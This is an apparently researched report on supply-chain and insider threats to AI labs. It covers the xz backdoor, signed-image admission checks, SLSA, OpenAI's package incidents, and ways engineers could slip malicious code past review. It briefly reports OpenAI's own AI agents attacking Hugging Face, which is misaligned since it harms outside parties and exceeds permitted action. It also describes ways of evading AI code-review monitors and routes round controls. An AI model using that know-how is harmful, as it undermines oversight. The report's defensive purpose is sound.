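Bunk (2024), in *New supply-chain security tool*, replied that Debian had regenerated the Autoconf files when it built the backdoored packages. The backdoor remained because build-to-host.m4 was ordinary source, in the form a programmer would edit, rather than a generated file. Bunk attached the file and asked, "Can you spot and describe the malicious part?" He also asked whether kpcyrd would have found it without knowing that something was there.

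Bunk was right about the proposed rule, because a distribution that deletes generated files and rebuilds them still uses the malicious one. He was probably also right that few people would recognise it by reading it. The test files support this, because they had been public since 23 February and nobody had objected. Jia Tan had committed them directly, without review, and had added no test that used them. Kekalainen thinks this looked like ordinary careless work, which only another xz developer might have questioned.

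Still, kpcyrd had a point, because a commit has a date and an author and shows exactly which lines changed. A reader would not have to find the file among tens of thousands of generated lines. The attacker also kept the script out of the repository despite having full access to it, which suggests that they considered a public commit riskier. The second release included a way to load further code from new test files, so that the attacker would not have to explain changes to the old ones.

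If a distribution had required a public pipeline to create each release archive and sign a provenance attestation for it, Jia Tan would have had to commit either the altered script or a pipeline step that inserted it. Other people would have had a chance to discover the backdoor, but they would still have had to recognise it.

### Half a second

In March 2024, Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL developer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins on a Debian development system were using too much processor time. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a program that checks how other programs use memory. Delalande's (2024) reply to Freund's report quotes it in full.

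Freund timed a failed login at about 0.3 seconds with the clean library and 0.8 with the backdoored one. He traced the extra time to liblzma, where the backdoor searched tables of function names each time sshd started. At first he thought somebody had compromised Debian's package, but he found the malicious code in the project's own releases.

The Valgrind errors appeared on Red Hat systems on 4 March, and four days later Jia Tan committed a supposed fix that Cox describes as a misdirection. Jia Tan made the real fix on 9 March by replacing the two malicious test files, and wrote in the commit message that the originals contained random data and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce.

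Freund publicly warned of the backdoor 34 days after the first malicious release. By then the code had reached openSUSE Tumbleweed, which delivers new software continuously, and several test versions of other Linux distributions. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that Freund apparently caught the backdoor before anyone could exploit it.

Much of this was luck. If the search had taken a hundredth of a second, Freund would have had no delay to investigate, and Kekalainen thinks the backdoor would most likely have stayed hidden for months or years. The change to systemd would have defeated the attack in later versions, but the developer who made it was only trying to reduce the number of libraries that systemd loads. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculates that the attacker knew about this change and hurried, which would partly explain the mistakes that exposed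 the backdoor.

Freund's skill and access to the source code also helped him find the backdoor. He could trace a slow login to a single library and then compare the release archive with the repository. At SolarWinds, investigators had looked into a suspicious support case but had not found the cause.

The discovery also gives little idea of how many similar backdoors exist, because nobody knows what share of them people happen to notice. If it is one in five, a single discovery would suggest about four more undetected, but if it is nine in ten, there are probably none. Kekalainen fears that there are others, partly because Debian has no system for verifying that its source archives match those of the original projects.

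Distributions could rely less on luck by automatically measuring how long important services take to start with each new version of a library and checking whether it causes new memory errors. They could then hold the update until somebody had explained any large change. This would probably have stopped 5.6.0, but the tests would have to run the software as a real server does. The backdoor stayed inactive if it detected certain debugging tools, and Freund did not see the delay when he first started sshd outside systemd. A more careful attacker could also write faster code to avoid a noticeable delay.

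### Old images that still contain the backdoor

Distributions removed the malicious versions within days, but copies remained in Docker images built while those versions were available. Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (12 August 2025) reports that 12 official Debian images on Docker Hub, the largest public registry of Docker images, still contained the backdoor. The ten with tags were dated 11 March 2024.

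Binarly, a security scanning company, then looked for images that other people had built on these Debian images. It found more than 35, including the Debian images themselves. One was for running GitHub pipelines and another was for running builds under Jenkins, an automation program, so the backdoor had reached machines that make other software. Several carried the "latest" tag or were the newest version in their repository.

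The total is probably higher. Docker Hub has nearly 12 million repositories, and Binarly searched only a hand-picked list. It did not look for images based on the affected Fedora and openSUSE versions, or for images built on those it had already found.

Binarly asked Debian to remove the 12 images. Debian declined because the images were outdated, according to TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images*. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes daily security news, warned that the images were still available from Debian's official account.

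The immediate danger is fairly small. An attacker needs the backdoor's secret key and a network connection to a container running sshd, and most containers don't run it. Debian has a reason to keep old images, since researchers and engineers may need to repeat an old build. But a person who downloads a backdoored image by mistake gets no warning from a signature check.

Pinning an image to a digest makes this problem worse, because it keeps a cluster on a backdoored image after everyone else has updated. The team therefore needs a list of the packages in each approved image. When someone discovers a malicious version, a program can search those lists for it, and the admission check can start rejecting the affected digests. Running containers need a separate search, because the admission check examines an image only when a job starts.

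## A compromised build system in an AI lab

In an AI lab, some jobs that pass an admission check can read the weights of an unreleased model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's monitoring or safeguards. The lab may protect the weights with strict logins and approvals, but a backdoored image with a valid signature gets all the access intended for its job. A compromised build system could produce hundreds of such images a day.

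### From commit to running job

Google has published a detailed account of how its code gets from an engineer to a running job. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, covers Borg, the system that schedules Google's own jobs on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines. Lees and Chuvakin (2025), who work at Google Cloud, describe the control as still in use in November 2025. It works as follows:

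1. An engineer proposes a code change, and at least one other engineer approves it.
2. An isolated build system makes the image and a provenance attestation, which also lists the dependencies.
3. Someone submits a job. By default, its settings go through the same review as code, including any command-line arguments.
4. Borg's central controller compares the image and settings with the policy for that service. If they comply, the controller gives the job a certificate, which the job uses to identify itself to other services and open the data it needs.
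5. At least once a day, a program compares running jobs with the current policies and notifies the owners of any job that no longer complies.

The certificate links the admission check to the data. Google requires strict checks for jobs that can read user data, but lets development jobs without such access run under looser rules. An AI lab could likewise require strict checks for jobs that can access its model weights and apply looser rules to development jobs that can't.

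Google makes some exceptions. In an emergency, a developer can bypass the check by giving a written reason, which alerts the central security team. Google also considers human review before each run a poor fit for machine-learning code that researchers keep changing, so it uses "alternative controls" there, which it doesn't describe.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published less. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes clusters in Microsoft's Azure cloud that run on Kubernetes, an open-source program for scheduling containers (running copies of images). Block's *Kube Policies BinauthZ* explains that Kubernetes does not itself verify who built or signed an image. Whoever runs the cluster has to add that check. OpenAI's admission policies limit what containers may do and which networks they can reach, but the post does not mention signatures, so it is unclear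 whether the clusters verify them.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) names build systems as a possible target of supply chain attacks and mentions a build pipeline with signature verification that uses SLSA. It does not give the SLSA level or explain whether research clusters verify signatures again when a job starts. Some of these gaps are deliberate. OpenAI withholds details of how it detects intruders, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* leaves out information that could help attackers.

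The examples below therefore use a hypothetical lab with this setup:

- A second person approves every code change on the main branch.
- One shared builder makes all images and signs both the images and their provenance attestations.
- The cluster accepts an image only if it has the builder's signature and an attestation that names the approved repository and the main branch.
- Employees need a colleague's approval to read weights. A training job receives its own credentials when it starts and can then open the files it needs.
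- Jobs can connect to a short list of internet addresses and no others.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each described parts of this, but the combination is an assumption.

### What a job's image can reach

A training job needs credentials to read training data, load a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and write new checkpoints. Code in the job's image normally runs with the job's full access, so even a small library that draws progress bars can read the weights.

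Whether malicious code can also reach other jobs' results depends on how the lab divides its storage and identities. At Google, several jobs may share one identity. In a lab that did the same, a malicious image in one job could read or overwrite another job's results, including the test results researchers use to decide whether a model is safe to release.

Copying the weights out of the cluster is harder than reading them, because the files are large. In February 2026, Anthropic described its weights as taking up multiple terabytes, and it limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold them. Sending out a 2-terabyte model would take about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second. A longer transfer gives the security team more time to notice it.

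The same limit does little to protect credentials. Sending out a 4-kilobyte key takes about three milliseconds, even over the slower connection. Anthropic has a separate control that rejects operations on sensitive resources if the request comes from outside approved networks, even with valid credentials. This makes a stolen credential much less useful on the thief's own computer, but it does not stop malicious code in the job, which is already on an approved network.

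Malicious code could damage a model without sending anything out, by altering the training data or changing the weights before the job saves them. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights, which could reveal that somebody had replaced the weights after training. But if a malicious image had tampered with training, the lab would register the altered weights as genuine, and the check would pass.

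### Which attackers the check stops

The following table applies the hypothetical lab's admission check to six attackers:

| Attacker | Does the check refuse the image? | What else could reveal the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with write access to the registry | Yes, if they alter an image; no, if they substitute an older signed one | Registry logs; a rule on which versions may run |
| Someone with a stolen laptop | Yes, if they build the image on the laptop | Unusual logins; the owner's report of the theft |
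| The author of a poisoned dependency | No | Package scanners; reports from other users; unexpected network connections |
| Someone inside the builder | No | An independent rebuild |
| Someone who can request signatures | Yes, unless they can also get a provenance attestation | Signatures that match no recorded build |
| A malicious committer | No | Code review; unexpected behaviour when the job runs |

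The laptop is more dangerous than the table shows, because a thief may not need a new image. Many research images contain Python, which runs whatever script the job's settings point to. If the laptop can submit jobs, the thief can start an approved image with a malicious script from shared storage. The image still passes verification because its signature does not cover the script.

Google's rule that settings go through review closes this gap, but it would be burdensome in a research lab, where people may change settings many times a day. A less burdensome rule would require reviewed scripts and settings only for jobs that can read weights. Anthropic also requires hardware security keys for logins and makes privileged users log in again every hour, so someone who stole a laptop would also have to steal the key or act before the login expired.

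An attacker could request signatures from a signing service without having access to a key. The e-commerce company Shopify built a signing service called Voucher. Every build pipeline automatically sends Voucher the location of the image it has just made, and Voucher examines the image and signs it. Teams outside security therefore have no signing keys to manage or lose. But an attacker who can send Voucher the same kind of request can submit their own image. One check is whether the image came from a repository that Shopify owns, which would not stop an attacker who could upload images there.

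In the hypothetical lab, an attacker with only this access would get a signature but no provenance attestation, so the cluster would refuse the image. The attestation adds protection only if the builder signs it separately, because an attacker could get both from a service that signs images and attestations on request.

An attacker inside the builder has the most freedom. They can change any image it makes and, if they also control its signing identity, write whatever they like in the attestations. A poisoned dependency gives its author less control, since the build records remain accurate and are very useful for cleaning up.

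### A base image poisoned for ten days

Suppose the hypothetical lab's builder makes 900 images a day, 300 of them from a shared base image that contains Python and the GPU libraries. On the morning of day 1, the team that maintains the base image updates it and unknowingly includes a malicious package. A researcher discovers the package on the evening of day 10.

By then the builder has made 3,000 images from the poisoned base. Each has a valid signature and a truthful provenance attestation, so the admission check accepts all of them.

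The attestations now help the security team find these images. Each one should list the digest of the base image, so a program can search for the poisoned digest. Engineers may also have used some of the 3,000 images as bases for others, whose attestations list only the image directly beneath them. The program therefore has to repeat the search:

A₀ = the poisoned base image

Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ plus every image whose attestation lists an image in Aₖ

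The search stops when a round finds nothing new. This does not work if the attestations name the base image only by a tag, since a tag can later point to a different image.

Next, the team has to stop the cluster from accepting the affected images. A list of digests is much more precise than the alternatives. Here is what each would reject, if none of the 3,000 had served as a base and the builder had used the same signing key for a year:

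| What the cluster rejects | Images rejected | Clean images among them |
|---|---|---|
| The digests found through provenance | 3,000 | 0 |
| Everything the builder made in the ten days | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Everything signed with the builder's key | 328,500 | 325,500 |

The new rule affects only jobs that have not started. A daily check like Google's would find running jobs that violate it, but Google's system notifies the owners and lets them decide how to respond. Malicious code with access to weights could keep running for a day before anyone received a notice, so the lab should stop such jobs immediately.

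The team also has to find out what the poisoned images did while they were running, which requires a log of each job's image digest, credentials and output files. It must replace the credentials of every job that ran a poisoned image and treat the output of those jobs as suspect. If a long training run restarted on a poisoned image on the morning of day 4, the last checkpoint the lab can trust dates from before the restart, so the lab may have to discard seven days of training.

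### When the builder has falsified its records

All of this assumes that the attestations are true. An attacker who controls the builder and its signing identity can put malicious code into an image and sign an attestation that lists only clean inputs. The signature is valid because the real builder made it.

Suppose the attacker falsified the records of 200 of the 3,000 images to name an earlier, clean base image. A search for the poisoned base image's digest would return the other 2,800, with no sign that any were missing. The team would block those and leave the 200 in use. Malware that inserts code during the build, as SUNSPOT did, does not need a poisoned base image, so there would be no such digest to search for.

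Searching the registry for the digest of the malicious layer is a partial check that does not rely on the builder's records. An image normally includes the layers of its base unchanged, so the search would find the 200 images unless the attacker had altered or merged the layers.

Once the team suspects the builder, it should stop using the attestations to decide which images are clean. The team has to reject everything the builder made since the break-in, and it may not know when that was. If the earliest possible date is 90 days ago, 81,000 images are suspect. The team can list them from the registry's upload records and the cluster's job logs, provided the builder could not change or delete those records and logs.

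An independent rebuild can show which of these images match their source, but rebuilding all 81,000 takes a lot of machine time, so it makes sense to start with the images that ran with access to weights. If the lab had routinely rebuilt those from the start, it would already have a second, independent set of records.

### OpenAI and the Axios package

OpenAI replaced signing certificates twice in 2026 after malicious packages reached its systems. The incidents show how close an ordinary JavaScript package can get to a signing key. Both involved applications that OpenAI distributes to customers, so they do not show how its research clusters work.

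The first package was Axios, which programs use to send web requests. It has more than 100 million downloads a week, according to SecurityWeek. In late March, attackers took over a lead maintainer's npm account and published two malicious versions, which were online for only a few hours. These versions installed a backdoor on Windows, macOS and Linux through an added dependency. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Revokes macOS App Certificate* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers attribute the attack to a North Korean group, UNC1069.

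On 31 March an OpenAI pipeline downloaded one of them and ran it. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), published on 10 April, says this pipeline was part of the process for signing Mac applications. The pipeline had access to the signing certificate and to the credentials OpenAI uses to submit software to Apple for notarisation. The affected applications were ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex's command-line tool and the Atlas browser.

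OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, based partly on when the malware ran, when the pipeline loaded the certificate, and the order of the steps. This suggests that the malware may have looked for the certificate before the pipeline loaded it, though OpenAI does not give the exact sequence. The company found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, altered its software or misused the certificate.

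It still treated the certificate as stolen. With the help of an outside forensics firm, it took several measures:

- It obtained a new certificate and published new versions of its Mac applications.
- It worked with Apple to prevent any further notarisation of software signed with the old certificate.
- It reviewed every past notarisation and found none that it had not expected.
- It compared its published software with what it had meant to release.
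- It set 8 May as the date for revoking the old certificate.

The review of notarisations is fairly good evidence, because notarisations go through Apple and leave a record. But a thief could sign a program without ever submitting it to Apple, and the review would miss it. macOS would block the program by default, although a user could override the warning.

OpenAI waited four weeks before revoking the certificate because revoking it would make macOS block new downloads and first launches of its older applications. Until then, the company relied on the notarisation block and promised to revoke the certificate sooner if it saw misuse. A lab that controls its own clusters has less reason to wait, since it can rebuild its images and does not depend on millions of people to install an update.

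OpenAI traced the incident to the pipeline's configuration, which referred to an action by a movable tag and set no minimum age for new packages. A minimum age alone would probably have prevented it, because the malicious versions disappeared quickly.

### OpenAI and the TanStack malware

The attack on TanStack came on 11 May, three days after the planned revocation. This time the malware ran on two employees' devices. OpenAI reported on 13 May that it had seen unauthorised access to a limited number of internal source code repositories that these employees could use. The company said the attackers stole some credentials from the repositories, but no other information or code.

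Those repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's Windows, macOS, iOS and Android applications. An attacker who compromised a laptop with access to the repositories could potentially copy a signing key and use it to sign software. The table of attackers lists compromising a laptop and being able to sign software separately, but here the first could lead to the second. Keeping the keys in a signing service would have kept them separate, at least for employees whose accounts could not request signatures.

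OpenAI again found no misuse of the credentials, no malicious software signed with its certificates and no changes to its published applications. It isolated the affected devices and accounts, ended the users' sessions, and replaced every credential in the affected repositories. It temporarily restricted the pipelines that deploy code and scheduled the old Mac certificate to be revoked on 12 June.

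After the Axios incident, OpenAI had begun to introduce better protection for pipeline credentials, a minimum age for packages, and software that checks the provenance of new packages. The two devices had not yet received the new settings, which OpenAI says would have prevented the download. That is plausible, mainly because of the minimum age. The malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance, so a provenance check alone might well have accepted them.

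OpenAI made the findings in both cases itself, with help from outside investigators. It had good reason to replace the certificates whatever it found, because someone could have a copy of the key even if no misuse is known.

### What to require of images that can read weights

A lab can reserve its strictest rules for images that run with access to weights, and configure the storage system to deny weights to any job whose image does not meet those rules.

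It can also reduce the number of such images. A researcher who only needs a model's answers can send questions to a server that holds the weights, so the experimental code never touches the files. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company also restricts, monitors and rate-limits this kind of access. Training a model further still requires code that can read and change the weights.

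**A separate, isolated builder** makes only the images that can read model weights. It meets SLSA Level 3's isolation rules and shares no cache with other builds, so an attack like the one on TanStack could not spread to it from a less protected build. It would still package a poisoned dependency, so it should use only packages and base images that the lab has already examined.

The lab would need extra machines and staff to maintain them, and builds would be slower. Suppose the lab makes 20 such images a day, and building without a shared cache takes 40 minutes instead of 10. That adds 10 hours of machine time a day, which is little for a company with a training cluster. Researchers may mind the extra half hour more. If the wait annoys them enough, they will move their code into scripts outside the image, where the signature doesn't cover it, so the rule has to include scripts.

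**Agreement between two builders.** The cluster lets an image read weights only if a second builder has produced the same digest from the same source. This is the only one of the four requirements that directly reveals a compromised builder. It doubles the machine time, but investigating mismatches is a much larger burden. If 5% of the 20 daily images differ and each takes an engineer two hours, the lab spends two engineer-hours a day on them. At the 79% mismatch rate that Solarin measured in ordinary projects, it would spend about 32, so the lab has to make its builds reproducible before it can enforce this rule.

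Whether the second builder is worth this depends on which attackers the lab wants to resist. A lab has a strong reason to use two builders if it wants to resist attackers like the SolarWinds intruders, who probably worked for a state. Anthropic's current protections for weights do not aim to stop state attackers with capabilities such as novel attack chains, or employees with continuing access to systems that process weights. Anthropic judges that stopping them would take more investment in security than it has made so far.

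A job should be able to read only the weights and data it needs and write only to its own folder, and it should lose this access when it ends. These narrow permissions limit the damage from any malicious image, whether the code came from a builder, a dependency or an employee. They do not protect the files the job legitimately uses.

The main drawback is the administrative work. Somebody has to define the permissions, jobs will fail when they are too narrow, and people have to wait for approvals. OpenAI's access system requires several people to approve access to storage that contains weights, and the permission expires after a set time. To reduce the work, OpenAI had GPT-4 suggest suitably narrow roles, which people then checked. A training run that lasts for weeks needs credentials that renew automatically, and malicious code in the image can use the renewed credentials too.

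**Restricted outbound traffic.** The job should have no internet access by default, and the lab should limit how fast the job can send data to any permitted address. The lab has to enforce both limits outside the image, since malicious code inside it could otherwise turn them off. These limits make it much harder to steal weights, and a blocked connection may be the first sign that an image contains a backdoor, but they don't stop code that quietly alters the training.

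Under network restrictions, researchers can no longer download packages and data whenever they need them, so the lab has to keep internal copies and add new items on request. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of how disruptive a sudden change can be. After an incident in which its own AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused many research workloads that could run code or use the internet. It then required stronger isolation from the internet and removed services that workloads had shared. The company says meeting the new standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and on 18 August a significant number of workloads were still waiting to resume. OpenAI does not separate the effects of the network restrictions from those of the other changes, and a lab that planned the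 restrictions in advance would probably face less disruption.

Full isolation from outside networks would go further. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it doubted this was feasible within one or two years. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes small prototype environments that the company built anyway, partly to measure how much productivity its researchers would lose. The October update gives no figures for that loss. Anthropic plans to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon. These should be easier to isolate than research jobs, because their code changes less often and they need fewer new packages from outside.

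## A malicious insider with commit rights in an AI lab

A second builder does not protect the lab if one of its own engineers commits the malicious code, because both builders will reproduce it.

Google (2019) defines insider risk as the possibility that employees use their access or their knowledge of the organisation to do harm. The definition also covers an outsider who has taken over an employee's account, which makes sense because a repository can't distinguish the two.

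RAND, a US research organisation, describes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) how a foreign intelligence service might recruit an insider. The service could bribe or threaten an employee, or train someone for years before they apply for a job. An employee may not know whom they are helping, because a recruiter can pose as a campaigner for openness to someone who thinks the lab is too secretive, or as an ally to someone who wants AI development to slow down.

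In the same hypothetical lab, a second person approves every change to the main branch. Suppose an engineer there wants to get malicious code into a job that can read or change model weights. The engineer could hide a flaw in code that a colleague reviews, change the build definition, use a research branch, or approve the change through a second identity.

### Hiding a flaw in reviewed code

The engineer writes a useful change, such as a faster way to save checkpoints, and includes a subtle error that lets other jobs read the saved weights. A colleague reads the change and approves it. Security specialists call a deliberate error like this a "bugdoor". If someone finds the error later, the engineer can say it was an accident.

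The signature proves that the lab's builder made the image, and the attestation correctly links the image to an approved commit. Neither is evidence that the colleague who approved the commit understood the change. SLSA lists bugdoors as a threat it does not currently address. It also does not address reviewers who approve changes without reading them, or two colleagues who collude.

The lab's main control here is better review. SLSA describes an optional rule that requires named experts for each part of a repository to approve any change to that part. A reviewer who knows the checkpoint code well is more likely to ask why the file permissions changed.

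Reviewers also need to see what they are approving. If a change adds an image containing a malicious message, and the review tool shows only that a binary file has changed, the reviewer cannot judge it. Jia Tan's test files for xz-utils caused a similar problem. In an AI lab, saved models and large datasets are just as hard to inspect. The lab can require a provenance attestation for each such file, which the review tool can verify and use to show which program made the file and from what data.

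### Changing the build definition

The build definition is a file that lists the steps the builder runs and the settings it uses. Without changing the program's source code, an engineer can add a build step that downloads an extra file, much as the Trivy attackers did. Changing a compiler setting can also alter what the finished program does.

In this case, the signature proves that the approved builder made the image, but not that the builder followed the usual instructions. The provenance attestation can show whether it did, as long as the cluster compares the build file and settings with the expected ones. In an example from SLSA, a package should be built with a workflow called release.yml, but an attacker builds it with debug.yml instead. A cluster that checked only the builder and the repository would accept the package.

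If the engineer edits the official build file on the main branch, all these values look normal, so a reviewer has to notice the change. A colleague who works on training may not realise why a new download step is dangerous, so the lab should give build files separate owners, such as the team that runs the builder, and require their approval for every edit.

SLSA's version of the expert rule lets a person who belongs to two expert groups approve a change on behalf of both. A lab that wants two separate judgements has to either keep anyone from belonging to both groups or require approvals from different people.

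Exceptions to a review requirement can also defeat it. SLSA describes a company that requires review for everything except documentation, which it identifies by the .md file extension. An attacker adds a malicious program called help.md without review and later gets a person or a workflow to run it. The list of code owners and the cluster's admission policy need the same protection as the build files, because an engineer who can change them without someone else's approval can disable those controls before adding malicious code.

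### Using a research branch

Researchers often want to try an idea before the code is ready for review, so a lab might set its builder to build and sign every branch (a separate line of changes within a repository) automatically. The engineer could then push malicious code to a personal branch and get a signed image that no colleague has reviewed.

The signature on an image built from an unreviewed branch is as valid as one on an image from the main branch, because the same builder signed both with the same key. It proves which builder made the image, but not that anyone approved the source. For jobs that can read weights, the admission check should accept only images built from a reviewed branch. The hypothetical lab already does this by requiring an attestation that names the main branch. If it relaxes that requirement for research jobs, it must also deny those jobs access to weights.

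SLSA allows a check that the commit an image was built from is "reachable" from the main branch, meaning that it appears somewhere in the branch's history. Suppose the engineer proposes two commits together, one that adds malicious code and another that removes it. The reviewer sees only the combined change, which looks harmless. If the repository keeps both commits, the malicious one becomes part of the main branch's history, and an image built from it would pass the check. SLSA's remedy is to combine each reviewed change into a single commit before adding it to the branch.

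Some researchers need to run new code on real weights. For them, RAND suggests a secure environment that accepts any code but limits how much data can leave, such as a server that returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. Copying a 1-terabyte model at that rate would take about 285 years. RAND advises a large safety margin, because a compressed or partial copy might still be useful to a thief.

Such a limit prevents theft but not false results. An engineer could use unreviewed code to make a dangerous model appear safe, and the test report would easily fit within 400 kilobytes. The lab should use reviewed code to repeat any test that affects a release decision.

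### Approving one's own change

The engineer can also propose a change from one account and approve it from another. The second account might belong to a colleague who left a laptop unlocked, or to a bot the engineer controls. The signature then proves that the builder made the image, and the review record shows that two accounts agreed to the change, but one person used both.

The rule therefore has to require a second person, and the lab has to know who can use each account. SLSA identifies bots as a common way around the rule. It recommends that organisations either stop bots from contributing or reviewing code, or require more human reviewers for changes involving a bot.

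An engineer can also get round the second person in other ways:

- After a colleague approves a harmless version, the engineer replaces it with a malicious one. The repository should cancel all approvals whenever a proposal changes.
- The engineer gets approval in a separate copy of the repository, where an accomplice may review code, and then moves the change across. An approval should count only for the repository and branch where the reviewer gave it.
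- An administrator switches off the review requirement, adds the code and switches the requirement back on. Changes to the rules should need a second administrator and leave a record that neither can edit.
- The engineer puts a colleague's name on the commit. Git, the most common version control system, lets authors enter any name, so the platform has to record which account actually submitted the change.

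None of this stops two real people who collude. The lab can require more reviewers or more senior ones, though SLSA warns of diminishing returns. Assigning reviewers at random would at least prevent the engineer from choosing an accomplice.

### SLSA's Source Track, level by level

Version 1.2 of SLSA added a Source Track, which grades how an organisation controls changes to its code. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels:

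| Source level | What it requires | Effect on a malicious engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A version control system that gives each version of the code a fixed identifier | Investigators can find the source of a given image |
| 2 | A complete history that nobody can rewrite, and signed records of who made each change and when | The engineer cannot erase a commit or easily blame someone else |
| 3 | The platform continuously enforces the organisation's own rules on protected branches and records that it did so | The engineer cannot skip a required test |
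| 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change to a protected branch | The engineer cannot add code alone |

Only Level 4 directly addresses the threat from someone with commit rights who follows the normal process. At Level 3 the organisation chooses its own rules, which need not include a second reviewer.

Level 3 makes it harder to suspend a rule in secret. If an administrator switches off a required test for ten minutes and adds a commit, the platform can no longer record the test as continuously enforced. The period of continuous enforcement has to restart from a later version, and anyone who checks the records can see this.

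The levels cover only changes made after the organisation adopts them. If a lab introduces two-person review for a five-year-old repository, the newest version can meet Level 4 while still containing a flaw that somebody planted the year before. A lab worried about insiders should therefore separately examine the older code that handles weights.

The platform produces two kinds of source attestation. The first records the details of a change, such as who proposed and reviewed it and which rules applied. The platform has to create this record at the time of the change, so that nobody can invent a history later. SLSA lets each platform choose the record's format. The second is a short summary of which level a version of the code meets, in a format that a cluster can check automatically.

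The cluster, or a program that acts for it, can connect an image to its review as follows:

1. It reads the commit from the builder's provenance attestation, after confirming that the attestation belongs to the image.
2. It finds the source summary for exactly that commit, in the expected repository and on the expected branch.
3. It confirms that a platform it trusts signed the summary.
4. It checks that the summary reports a pass and the required level.

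One difficulty with step 4 is that the specification defines Level 4, but its list of permitted labels for the summary stops at Level 3. A lab that wants to require two reviewers should check what its platform writes in the summary. The specification also lets the lab define its own property for two-person review if the name begins with ORG_SOURCE_.

This check would reject the image from a research branch and any image whose commit lacked a second approval. It would accept the bugdoor, because a colleague approved that change. SLSA recommends, but does not require, that reviewers consider at least the security of the code, and a platform could hardly verify that they had.

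### Google's Binary Authorization for Borg

Google combines these controls in the system that admits jobs to its clusters. The system's main purpose is to stop an employee acting alone from accessing user data, whether the employee is malicious, has lost control of an account, or was given access by mistake.

Google keeps most of its source code in one large repository. Each change needs approval from a second engineer and from the owners of the affected system. The attestations from Google's build system include the full build settings.

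Each service has its own policy for which code and settings may run under its identity. Changing the policy is itself a code change and goes through review, so an engineer cannot quietly loosen the rule before starting a job. By default, the policy covers a job's settings as well as its code, and it has two requirements for the code:

- Google can trace the image back to source code that people can read. It keeps this source for at least 18 months, even if the author never submitted it to the main repository.
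- The code comes from a specified place in the repository, which generally means that somebody reviewed it.

The check applies even to employees authorised to start the job. Usually only the people responsible for running a service can start or change jobs under its identity, so the engineer who wrote the code may not be able to run it with access to the data.

The looser policy for a service without sensitive data may require only that the source be traceable. An AI lab could apply this policy to research branches, so that investigators could read the exact source of an unreviewed image if something went wrong. The lab would need to retain the source long enough for an investigation, since an engineer could otherwise delete the branch after the job.

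When Google imports a new version of an open-source package, it checks that the update is appropriate, but it acknowledges that it often can't apply its own review rules to every change outside developers made. An engineer who wants to avoid close review could propose updating a package to a version that already contains a backdoor. The reviewer would see a routine request for the latest version.

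The system also gives little protection if the author and the reviewer collude, because it limits only what one person can do alone. Google gives no figures for attacks it has stopped, so its account is better evidence that a large company can enforce such rules than that the rules catch determined insiders.

Google began with volunteers before making the rules compulsory. Its conditions were favourable because most teams already used the same repository, review tool, build system and cluster software, and code review was already routine. An AI lab whose research groups each have their own repositories and scripts would have to standardise them first or write separate checks for each group.

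### How often does review find the flaw?

Review is most likely to help when an insider commits openly malicious code that nobody else has read. A contractor with repository access at SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, pushed a commit that redirected cryptocurrency to themselves. According to SLSA, a second reviewer could have caught it, which is plausible because the code sent money to the wrong place.

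A disguised flaw is harder for reviewers to catch. In a study published in 2021, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent patches to the Linux kernel's mailing list to see whether they could deliberately introduce vulnerabilities. According to SLSA, review caught most of the vulnerabilities but not all.

This shows that expert review can find planted flaws and may miss some, but it doesn't give a detection rate that an AI lab could use. The kernel's reviewers judged patches sent by email, whereas a reviewer at a company may sit next to the author and trust them more. But an employee who is caught could lose their job or face prosecution, so even moderately good review may deter some people.

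To see what more reviewers could add, suppose that each has an illustrative 40% chance of noticing a particular flaw, independently of the others.

| Reviewers | Chance that at least one notices | Gain from the last reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40 points |
| 2 | 64% | 24 points |
| 3 | 78% | 14 points |
| 4 | 87% | 9 points |

The real gains are probably smaller, because all the reviewers read the same misleading description from the author, and a reviewer who knows that three others will look at the code may take less care. Giving two reviewers different tasks may be better. For instance, one could check whether the change works while the other looks for ways to abuse it.

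A lab's security team can measure the detection rate of its reviewers by proposing changes that contain known flaws, making sure nobody can merge them, and counting how many flaws the reviewers find. If they found 20 out of 50, the estimate would be 40%, with a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of flaws the team planted, and a real insider might write flaws that are harder to find.

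AI models can also review code, without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. But an insider may be able to test changes privately against the lab's reviewing model before proposing one. Suppose the model flags 80% of malicious changes, and the insider writes ten different versions. If its verdicts were independent, the chance that at least one version passed would be about 89%. The insider would submit only a version that passed, so an 80% detection rate measured on a fixed set of flaws would greatly overstate the model's chance of catching the submitted change.

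The lab can log every request to the reviewing model and look for people who repeatedly submit slight variations of suspicious code. It can also run a second automated reviewer that engineers can't query. RAND similarly recommends that high-security labs have several monitoring systems that most employees cannot see.

### ByteDance and xAI

In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern whom it accused of sabotaging the training of an AI model. The company said this affected a research project but not its commercial models. It is unclear which controls would have helped, because the accusation doesn't establish whether the intern used a signed image or got past a code review. But the case suggests that an insider may want to damage training rather than steal weights, and that even junior staff may have enough access to do so.

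It is clearer what failed at xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok. In May 2025 xAI announced that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. The change had bypassed the company's review process for prompts. xAI promised more checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.

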